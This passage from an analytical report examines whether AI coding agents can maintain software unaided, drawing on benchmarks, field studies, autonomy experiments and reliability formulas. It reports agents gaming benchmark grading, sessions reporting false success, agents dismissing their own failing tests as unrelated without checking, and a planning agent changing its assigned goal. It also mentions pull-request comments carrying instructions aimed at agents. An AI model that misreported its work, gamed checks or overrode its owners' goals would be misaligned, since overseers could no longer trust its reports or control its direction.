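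The rewrite also has to be correct. If each features-only run in that experiment counts as one attempt to regenerate the package, nearly two-thirds of the attempts lacked at least one required behaviour, even with written specifications. A rewrite could break any feature, whereas an ordinary change mostly risks breaking the code it touches. Both *R* and the specification grow with the program. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite a trial in which a tool that works from specifications turned one bug fix into four user stories with sixteen acceptance criteria. Those documents can contradict each other or go out of date, as code can.

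A rewrite is more likely to lose behaviour that nobody wrote down. After several years, the treasurer's spreadsheet may depend on the order of columns in the booking site's monthly report, and the coaches may rely on booking courts without a member number. No specification or test covers either behaviour. The old code preserves both by accident, and a new version would probably drop at least one. Patel and colleagues found a small example of this in rewritten functions that handled invalid input differently from the originals.

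Servera Bondroit had a similar experience outside the experiment, while building an application to coordinate home energy-saving work. Sign-in worked in an early version. A coordinating agent then sent a backlog of more than 180 issues to parallel agents, which also moved the code to a new structure. After five days they had finished 47 issues and the checks were passing, but Servera Bondroit could not sign in. The checks had confirmed that the new version started, restarted and turned away strangers, but not that staff could get in. Staff needed a separate record linking each login to a person, and the new version lacked the records that the old one had. This is one participant's account of a training project with invented data, and the fault lay as much in the deployment as in the code. Still, an agent that checks a rebuilt program only against its written requirements could easily make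 the same mistake.

Stored data can make a rewrite fail even when the new code is good. Suppose the club began recording members' ages in its third year, and the old program treats a blank age as an adult. A rewritten program that reads a blank as zero would give junior discounts to the club's longest-standing members. Tests that start with an empty database would not expose this error. Rollback also offers less protection, because if the new program has converted seven years of bookings to its own format, restoring the old code does not convert them back.

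## How much human help do agent-maintained projects still need?

In software that people depend on, a person usually still approves each change an agent makes, or at least sets the rules for approving it. How much work that person does is harder to establish. Controlled studies measure whether experienced developers would accept agents' code, and researchers have followed one company's records for more than two years. But most accounts of agents running nearly unsupervised come from the people who set them up.

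### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Human review would matter little if reviewers approved nearly everything that agents wrote. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 pull requests from five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

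The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged long ago, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

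In the second review, 68% of the human-written patches passed, although all of them had already passed one review. Requiring an agent to satisfy every reviewer every time would therefore hold it to a standard that human developers do not meet.

For unattended maintenance, rejections matter more when the patch did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, because later changes would build on those faults. Other rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which hurts users much less. Overall acceptance barely improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

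The study probably understates what agents can do now. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers had responded to comments on their patches. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

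### Grading current models by a maintainer's standards

Asking maintainers to read hundreds of patches is slow, so two newer benchmarks turn their standards into automatic checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. An agent that commits any of these faults gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets.

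Some checks are ordinary hidden tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they test the new behaviour. A language model judges readability and fit with the project's style.

One task was to add a function that would print every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change. Regression tests cannot catch such a fault because the output stays correct until someone makes a later change.

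*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that block a merge. Many of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a tennis club reports double bookings on its website and its phone app has the same fault, a thorough agent would also find and fix the fault in the app.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 projects, with requests written like messages from a colleague. The basic solve rate counts solutions that behave correctly. The "tasteful" rate counts only those that also pass four quality checks, which cover the task's own rubric, unnecessary code, the project's conventions and a comparison with an expert's solution. The comparison is made by two language models that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers.

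| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 56.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44.0% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |

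If a model scores 45.5% on FrontierCode, maintainers would merge at least 45.5% of its solutions, because a solution they would merge can still lose points for style. However, Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which makes all of them look slightly better.

On Senior SWE-Bench, 38% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions are incorrect, and more than a third of the correct ones fail a quality check. The incorrect solutions are the bigger obstacle to working alone, and their share has hardly changed since July, when 62.1% of Claude Opus 5's solutions were correct. Over the same months, the best "tasteful" score, which counts only correct solutions that pass the quality check, rose from 34.7% to 39.3%, or about four tasks.

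Different models solve different tasks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that three models tied in July with 33 tasks each. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, while 55 of the 95 were solved by at least one. An owner could run all three models and keep the best result, but would need a reviewer to recognise which one was best. The 95 tasks also exclude five on which top models had gamed the grading, and an owner can't exclude such cases.

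Neither benchmark includes scores for human developers, who would probably fall well short of 100%. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because the original developers missed edge cases that the audit uncovered.

### What happens after the merge?

A reviewer who rejects a change is predicting that it will cause trouble. The best data on whether trouble follows come from a mid-sized business software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

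Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.5-fold. The rest of the rise came from changes that affected all developers at once, which could include better models.

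The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Both measures are rough. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The data also leave out incidents that users noticed. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about slow decline.

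Human review shrank while this happened:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By April 2026, about a third of pull requests received no review from a second person, and reverts had not increased. This is the most encouraging field evidence that owners can reduce review, but it falls well short of showing that they can do without people. A developer still started the work and could try out the result, and the company had begun approving some changes automatically, presumably the ones it considered safe.

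Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age itself may not explain the difference. Still, most software that needs maintaining is old, and the gains in new repositories may not carry over to it. He et al. also consider the company a near-ideal case, with unlimited tool budgets and a management keen on AI.

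The public code of organisations that develop AI shows a smaller shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of these organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as before agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%.

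Other observational studies are less reassuring about the code itself. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured rising complexity. Popescu and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that agent-written code churns more, meaning that later edits change or remove more of it. These findings are consistent with the flat revert share, because developers undo changes that fail immediately but keep awkward code that makes later work harder.

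### Three attempts to take people out

The published attempts that went furthest in letting agents run on their own used three different arrangements. A person approved every change in one, the owners supervised lightly in another, and nobody intervened in the third.

Holloran (2026), a software developer, describes the first in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that builds a list of tasks for his eight repositories. The list starts with repairing a broken main version, followed by pull requests with failing checks, his review comments, open issues, and finally follow-up ideas from earlier work. Other agents write the code. Before one of them can open a pull request, a separate model has to read the edit without seeing that agent's reasoning and find no problems.

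Holloran's safeguards mainly limit the demands on his attention. The agents work under an account that can open pull requests but cannot approve or merge them. They ask for his review only when every automatic check passes. Decisions he must make go into a file of numbered questions, and the affected work waits until he answers. Each pull request also lists the review findings the agent chose not to act on, and he reads that list first.

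In one November run, the agents opened 36 pull requests and he merged 33 within a few hours, so he had only minutes for each. That is very little work per change, but it still counts as help because he sends some changes back. He also had to look after the system itself, including logins that failed silently and sessions that reported success when something had gone wrong. The agents have written 98 notes on past failures for later sessions to read, some of which correct earlier notes.

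Holloran chose which run to describe and gives no defect counts or overall rejection rate. The repositories are his own, and several are small websites. His account is good evidence that one person can supervise agents across eight modest projects, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if he stopped reading the agents' work.

HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents, spent three or four months supervising its agents only lightly. Its founder, Dex Horthy, says in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* that the team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four separate processes passing messages in several different ways, and the company eventually abandoned all of it.

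Horthy thinks agents copy patterns from the existing code, so one poor decision becomes a precedent. That fits the case of the agent that repeated its own faulty way of splitting text after finding it in the repository. If he is right, code debt can ruin a project even though Pan and colleagues could not detect it over three changes. But this is one project whose owners chose not to correct it, and Horthy's business depends on engineers staying in charge of design. The project shows that lightly supervised agents can ruin a codebase within months, but not how often they do.

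*TheBotCompany* uses no human help after set-up. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents a description of 20 to 80 words for each of four new programs: a simulator of an Apple processor, a database, a Python interpreter and a compiler for the LaTeX typesetting language. One managing agent plans the next milestone, a second has it built, and a third checks the result and can reject it. The agents completed 164 milestones in a total of 142 hours, at a cost of about $1,500.

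The LaTeX compiler was the longest run, with 95 milestones over 63 hours. Its cost per milestone did not rise as the code grew (correlation with milestone position −0.06), which is some evidence that costs can stay level over a much longer chain than the benchmarks use. However, the planning agent chose the size of each milestone, which may have affected this result.

The checking agent rejected 18.6% of the compiler's milestones, and the team repaired or reversed the damage. In a typical episode, the planner tried a layout fix on section headings although its notes listed the same technique as a known failure. The notes described the failed technique as "per-paragraph", so the planner treated headings as a different case. Output quality fell, and the team undid the change. Holloran's agents had a similar problem with incorrect notes. An agent that relies on written memory for seven years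 would have to keep correcting it.

Lyu and colleagues count all four projects as successes, but the compiler is a success only if the planner was allowed to change the goal. The goal in the project description was to produce PDF files identical to those of another compiler. The planner decided this was impossible, aimed for visual similarity instead, and stopped at an average similarity of 99.21%. That was sensible, but an owner would expect to make that kind of decision.

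These projects resemble maintenance less than their length suggests. Nobody was using the programs, the requirements stayed fixed, and three of the four had an automatic test of correctness from the start, so they are close to Lehman's S-type programs. Each result comes from a single run, and Lyu and colleagues present the four projects as a feasibility study.

For comparison, Silas Alberti, Cognition's research head and an enthusiastic professional user, puts the current limit at about one night. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to keep working until morning.

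### Work that the benchmarks leave out

Writing code is only part of maintenance, and the evidence on the other duties is much thinner.

**Dependency updates.** Many projects use Dependabot, a GitHub service that opens a pull request whenever an outside package has a new version. These requests go stale as the project changes, and Holloran's agents bring them up to date and fix failing checks before he merges them. At the company He et al. studied, routine upkeep, which includes dependency updates, grew in step with all other work. Neither source isolates the difficult part, adapting the code when a new version behaves differently. The closest test is a single milestone in SWE-Milestone, the upgrade of a Redis library.

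**Security patches.** FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches, but its headline score combines them with other tasks. During quality control, one of Cognition's agents found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged, and people reviewed the finding before reporting it to the maintainers. This and the bugs Claude fixed while proving libraries safe from crashes suggest that finding and patching faults is among the duties agents do best. Agents also create security work. Holloran's list of mistakes includes trusting strangers' comments on pull requests, which can contain instructions for the agent, and letting access tokens leak into session records.

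**Outages.** When a service fails, someone has to work out why from logs and measurements, and often no line of code is at fault. In one test incident, the servers were down because someone had taken them offline for maintenance. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes ITBench-AA, which gives a model zero for an incident if it misses any root cause. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.8%. Both models are now several generations old, and models have improved quickly on related work. On APEX-SWE, which tests connecting systems and diagnosing them from their logs, Claude Fable 5 reached 65.5% in June, 20 points above the previous leader, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). But diagnosis is only the first step, and neither benchmark makes an agent responsible for a live service.

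**Migrations.** Moving code to a new framework suits agents because the old version shows what the new one should do. Only one of the 50 public tasks in Senior SWE-Bench is labelled a migration. It involves reworking login code and has the second-highest solve rate, at 78%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Moving data is riskier, because a wrong conversion can destroy the only copy of a record. None of these benchmarks or field studies tests an agent on a live database holding years of records. The closest evidence is Servera Bondroit's rebuilt application, which lost the records that let staff sign in.

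**Deciding what to build.** The definition of unaided maintenance lets owners keep this duty, but it is hard to say where the duty ends. Holloran's agents already propose new work, and the LaTeX compiler's planner changed the goal. Cognition says that, in its experience with Devin, models still struggle to work out what users want and which unstated limits apply, so people have to step in. Repeated corrections of that kind count as review.

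The table combines this evidence with the earlier results from Meta's clean-up agent. If agents maintained the software unaided, the owner would keep only the duty in the last row.

| Duty | What agents do now | What people still do | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs and adding features | Write most of the code at some companies | Read some of the changes and send the unsuitable ones back | Company records and benchmarks |
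| Reviewing code | Check most pull requests | Comment on about one in five and decide which can skip human review | One company's records |
| Keeping builds and tests working | Repair failures before asking for review | Correct false lessons, fix logins and settings | One developer's account |
| Updating dependencies | Refresh pending updates and fix failing checks | Approve the update and judge whether it is safe | One developer's account |
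| Patching security faults | Find faults and write patches | Confirm findings, report them and protect access keys | Vendors' reports |
| Handling outages | Name every cause in just under half of test incidents | Diagnose the rest and restore the service | Benchmark of mid-2026 models |
| Migrating code | Do much of the rewriting | Plan the move and check the result | Vendors' reports and one benchmark task |
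| Migrating data | Unknown | Plan the conversion, check the records and keep a way back | None from controlled or field studies |
| Cleaning up and redesigning | Carry out routine clean-up | Edit about two-thirds of the clean-ups that land, and redesign the architecture | Meta's records |
| Deciding what to build | Suggest follow-up work | Choose the goals and settle ambiguous requests | Personal accounts |

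## How can test results be turned into a prediction about thousands of changes?

Benchmark chains stop at about twenty steps, while seven years of maintenance takes about 1,750 changes. A forecast has to extrapolate the rest, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions used.

### If nobody repairs anything

Suppose each change succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how earlier changes went, and nobody repairs failures. The chance that a codebase is undamaged after *n* changes is then *p*ⁿ.

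| Success rate per change | Undamaged after 71 changes | After 1,000 | After 1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 43 million |
| 99.9% | 93% | 37% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 84% |

A SWE-CI task spans an average of 71 developer commits. But an owner who wants a 95% chance of seven years without damage needs an agent that fails only about once in 34,000 changes.

SWE-CI's zero-regression rate seems usable in this formula. *SWE-CI Benchmark*, a web summary of the results, reports a rate of 0.76 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If every run lasted the full 20 rounds and the risk was the same in each, the risk per round was 1 − 0.76^(1/20), or about 1.4%. At that risk, only about one codebase in 900,000 would get through 1,000 rounds without a regression.

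Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. Strong models finish early, and if Opus 4.6 typically needed five rounds, its risk per round was 5.3%. If risk is instead measured per developer commit, it is about 0.4%, and 2% of codebases would get through 1,000 commits without a regression. Some tasks may also be easier to break than others. If the agent could never have broken 76 of the 100, its zero-regression rate would stay at 0.76 however long the runs lasted. The same test result is therefore consistent with a long-run zero-regression rate anywhere from almost zero to 76%.

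### Does the risk stay the same?

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general form. If λₜ is the chance that change *t* fails when no earlier change has, the chance of getting through *n* changes is

(1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Two studies of agents on single long tasks suggest that λₜ, which statisticians call the hazard, rises as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that success fell faster than *p*ⁿ predicts. For one model, the formula predicted 33% success on long tasks, but the observed rate was 22%. However, the average across all ten models was 50.5%, above the 34% that the formula predicts for a model with the average score on short tasks. When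 errors depend on one another, the success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

*FeatureArc*, where agents extend their own features, is closer to maintenance. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, between 67% and 78% passed the next one, with no decline at later stages. This is encouraging, but the average pass rate could stay level even if each remaining agent's risk of failure were rising, because weak agents and hard tasks drop out of the group early.

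### Adding repair

In practice, agents and their owners fix faults, so a codebase can recover. We count a codebase as healthy if all earlier behaviour works and the agent has delivered every request so far, and as broken otherwise. The break rate *b* is the rate at which healthy codebases become broken, and the repair rate *r* is the rate at which broken ones become healthy.

Let *h* be the share of codebases that are healthy now. After one more change, the healthy ones are those that stayed healthy plus those that recovered:

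next *h* = (1 − *b*) × *h* + *r* × (1 − *h*)

The share stops moving when breakages balance recoveries, which means *b* × *h* = *r* × (1 − *h*). Solving for *h* gives

long-run healthy share = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

The starting point does not matter in the end, because each change multiplies the distance from this level by (1 − *b* − *r*).

In the SWE-Maintain experiment by Pan and colleagues, 43.4% of changes to healthy code left it broken and 1.9% of changes to broken code left it healthy. At these rates, the formula gives a long-run chance of being healthy of 0.019 / 0.453, or about 4%. A codebase that starts healthy would have a 9% chance of being healthy after five changes.

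To keep software healthy 95% of the time, the repair rate *r* has to be 19 times the break rate *b*. If *b* is 5%, *r* has to be 95%, but if *b* is 1%, an *r* of 19% is enough. If *b* is above about 5.3%, the target can't be met even if every repair succeeds at the first attempt.

| Break rate | Healthy share if *r* = 2% | If *r* = 19% | If *r* = 50% | If *r* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 49% | 71% | 83% |
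| 5% | 29% | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Two agents with the same healthy share can differ greatly in how often their software breaks and how long it stays broken. With *b* at 5% and *r* at 95%, the tennis club's site would break about 83 times in seven years, usually for one change. With *b* at 0.1% and *r* at 1.9%, it would break once or twice, and each fault would last about 53 changes, or more than ten weeks at one change per working day. The club might prefer frequent short faults, while a payroll department would probably want neither pattern.

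The formula also shows when extra repair work does harm. An agent that repairs 60% of broken codebases but breaks 5% of healthy ones raises the share of healthy codebases only while that share is below 92%. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) describes how an agent can do such damage by fixing a bug, then receiving an error report produced before the fix and bringing the bug back in its next revision.

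### Failures that nobody can undo

The two-state model assumes that every failure is reversible. Wang and colleagues add a third state for irreversible failure, such as a migration that destroys the club's only booking records. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of damaging a clean run and a 5% chance of turning existing damage into permanent failure. Raising the chance of repairing damage at each step from zero to 25% increases the chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

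With the same numbers, the chance of surviving 1,750 steps is about one in 3,000, even at the higher repair rate. If some damage keeps becoming permanent, repair only delays failure. Backups and restrictions on destructive commands therefore matter more over seven years than in a benchmark, where the evaluator can reset everything.

### Has anyone tested the balance formula?

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) derives the same formula for a different kind of maintenance. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised written requirements for 13 old credit-card programs. After each revision, it answered the same 785 questions about what the code does, using only the requirements. The first revision corrected 63% of the wrong answers and made 5% of the right ones wrong, which implies that 92% of answers would be right in the long run. After six more revisions,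 93% were right.

The formula predicted the level well from a single revision, even though neither rate was stable. By the seventh revision, the repair rate had fallen from 63% to 37% and the break rate from 5.2% to 2.9%. The forecast held because both fell by similar proportions. Erata and colleagues warn that any forecast must also assume that the rates will hold, and nothing guarantees that they would fall in proportion in a growing codebase.

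### Why 4% is not a forecast

The SWE-Maintain rates illustrate the formula without measuring how a real agent-run system would fare, for four reasons.

**The healthy and broken groups contain different tasks.** Codebases stayed healthy mostly where requests were easy. When agents started every task from the developers' working code, 66% of changes failed, rather than 43%. At that break rate, the long-run share would be under 3%.

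**Most of the breakage comes from new requests that agents did not complete.** On the developers' code, agents failed to complete the new request about 54% of the time. In another 12% of cases, they completed it but left an earlier test failing. An owner who discarded failed changes would be missing some new features, but the old ones would still work.

Nobody asked the agents to repair anything, so they had to notice a fault before they could fix it. The repair rate *r* is therefore roughly the chance of noticing a fault times the chance of fixing it once noticed. In *FeatureArc*, agents noticed an earlier error in about 5% of the stages that followed a failure and repaired it in 68% of those, so *r* was about 3.5%. With a break rate of 30% per stage, the long-run share of stages that pass is about 10%. If users reported every fault and agents still repaired 68%, that share would be about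 69%.

Agents repair far more faults when something else finds them. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were asked to repair rule violations in 25 pull requests, with and without being given a list of findings. The list raised the repair rate from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Fable. Sonnet with the list repaired about twice as many violations as Fable, a stronger model, did without it. But rule violations that a checker can name are probably easier to fix than a misunderstood refund policy.

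**The rates may change with age.** Three changes are too few to show whether *b* rises or *r* falls as a codebase grows.

The two-state model also simplifies by treating a codebase with one fault and a codebase with fifty as equally broken. A model could track the backlog of faults instead. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of adding a fault, and each existing fault has a 2% chance of being repaired per change. The backlog settles at an average of 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5 open faults, and about 8% of codebases have none. With the same numbers, the two-state formula gives 29%, because it assumes that one repair fixes every fault.

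### Letting the risk and cost grow

Reliability engineers use a simple formula for machines that fail more often as they wear out or less often as they settle in. For an agent maintaining software, it gives the expected number of failures in the first *n* changes as *a* × *n*ᵏ, where *a* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1, as it does when developers keep removing the causes of failures. Suppose an agent fails once in its first 100 changes. The expected number of failures by change 1,750 is then about 4 if *k* is 0.5, 17 or 18 if *k* is 1, and 73 if *k* is 1.5. One failure in 100 changes is too little data to show which value of *k* is right.

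Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can link the trend to a cause. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) explains its most common form, the Cox model, in a study of open-source communities. Applied to maintenance, it would say that

risk of change *t* = baseline risk at *t* × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x* values are measurements such as lines of code, erosion or the size of the request, and each β measures how strongly one of them raises the risk. If every extra 1,000 lines multiplied the break rate by 1.1, the rate would rise 6.7-fold as a system grew from 10,000 to 30,000 lines. With a starting break rate of 1% and a repair rate of 19%, the system would go from being healthy 95% of the time to 74%.

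These methods also make proper use of runs that end without a failure, which statisticians call censored. Suppose five test runs are planned for 20 changes each. Two fail, at changes 5 and 12, and three finish without a failure. Averaging only the failed runs suggests that a codebase lasts 8.5 changes. Counting all 77 changes across the five runs gives two failures, or about one every 38 changes.

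Censoring is a problem when the reason a run ends is related to the risk. On SWE-CI, agents that finish early leave the data, so the later rounds contain mostly weak models and hard tasks. That could make the risk appear to rise with age when it does not.

Researchers have only begun to apply hazard models to AI agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a step-by-step hazard model to agents that choose at each step whether to claim or defer. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a Cox model with measures of an agent's health as inputs, but its survival curves are hypothetical. Neither paper covers software maintenance.

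Cost per change needs its own trend line. A cost that doubles over 1,750 changes rises by only 0.04% per change and 4% over 100 changes, which is too little to see in a short chain. In SWE-Maintain, agents used about 3% more tokens on their own code than on the developers', with an interval from 3% fewer to 8% more. Rising cost can also raise the break rate. If the owner caps spending per change, an agent that needs to spend more each year to understand the code will eventually reach the cap before it finishes.

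### How many changes does a test need?

If each change fails with probability *ε*, the chance of no failures in *n* changes is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This is never more than e^(−*εn*), a bound that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also uses for chains of reasoning steps. The bound drops to 5% when *εn* reaches about 3. After *n* changes with no failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/*n*.

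| Failure rate to rule out | Clean changes needed | Changes needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 34,000 | 102,000 | 161,000 |

One SWE-CI run of 20 rounds without a failure shows only that the risk per round is below about 15%. Evaluators can get a tighter bound by pooling projects. If changes were independent, 100 projects with 30 failure-free changes each would put the failure rate for young codebases below 0.1%. The actual bound would be looser, because changes to the same project share its weaknesses. Testing 30 changes per project also doesn't show how often agents fail at the 1,000th change.

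Repair rates are harder to measure as agents improve, because there is less to repair. With a break rate of 1%, a run of 1,000 changes produces about ten breakages. If the agent repairs eight of them, the 95% interval for the repair rate runs from 49% to 94%. That interval is narrow enough when *b* is 1%, because any repair rate above 19% is sufficient, but it is too wide when *b* is 5%. Evaluators can get more data by starting agents from code that is already broken, as Li and colleagues did with failed attempts. However, planted faults may not resemble the ones agents make.

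### Which measurements would predict the most?

The ranking below gives priority to what the formulas need, then to how well anyone can measure it today.

| Rank | Measurement | Role in the arithmetic | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break rate | Limits what any amount of repair can achieve | Several estimates, for short chains only |
| 2 | Repair rate | Sets the long-run healthy share together with the break rate | Measured mostly for agents that nobody told about the fault |
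| 3 | Quality of the agent's own tests | Lowers the break rate and raises the repair rate | Early results, mostly poor |
| 4 | Cost slope | Decides whether an owner can afford to continue | Short chains that mix cost with harder requests |
| 5 | Erosion slope | Matters only if erosion raises the break rate or the cost | Easy to measure, with almost no link to failures so far |

The break rate comes first because of the 5.3% ceiling. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best published figure in *FeatureArc*, failing 21% of stages that followed a clean history. However, the developers' version of a typical stage changes 426 lines, about 25 times as many as an ordinary maintenance event. If risk grew in proportion to lines changed, the same agent would break about 1% of ordinary changes, and a repair rate of 19% would be enough. This estimate is speculative because *FeatureArc* gives agents detailed specifications,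 while a one-sentence request for "junior discounts" is easy to misread however little code it needs.

The agent's own tests rank third because they affect both rates. If an agent writes a faulty change 20% of the time and its tests catch half of the faults before the change goes live, the break rate is 10%. If the tests catch 95%, the break rate is 1%. Tests are also the main way an agent can notice old faults without a user complaining.

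Agents' tests are currently nowhere near that good. In *FeatureArc*, the agent's own tests passed at the end of about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests and 77% of the stages that worked, so a pass was almost no evidence that the code was right. When the final test failed, the agent called the failure unrelated or old in 321 of 367 stages, but it checked this against the starting code in only 23 of them. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which asked agents to find and fix as many bugs as they could, found that they tested more with programs they wrote themselves than with the project's test suite, and those programs can't catch mistakes in later changes if the agent throws them away.

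The tests that agents do leave behind are improving. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) includes ratings of tests from one project, Quay. Of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, 10.3% were rated critically flawed, compared with 3.7% of those by later models. These ratings measure how well the tests are written, but a forecast requires data on the share of real faults the tests catch.

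The cost slope ranks below the two rates because it determines how long maintenance is worth paying for, and falling model prices may offset a moderate rise for years. It would rank higher if costs in long runs grew by 20% a year at fixed prices, as they did for the telephone switching system.

Erosion is the easiest of the five to track because a script can compute it after every change. In SlopCodeBench, however, it had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint. It would become useful if a hazard model fitted to several hundred changes per codebase gave it a coefficient clearly above zero, but no published run of agent-made changes is long enough to fit such a model.

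## What do current trends and forecasters say about the date?

Nobody has tested agents on enough software changes to forecast directly when they could maintain software indefinitely, so forecasters mostly start from the time horizon, which has a longer record. METR has estimated it for models going back to 2019. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

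### How METR derives a time horizon

METR tests each model several times on each of a large set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, each with an automatic check for success. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

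METR then fits a curve that links task length to success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

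Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours (*h*), but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a little over an hour. Those two figures put β at about 0.6.

METR's time-horizon estimates are rough. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite it used in early 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that a systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure.

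### What METR found in November 2026

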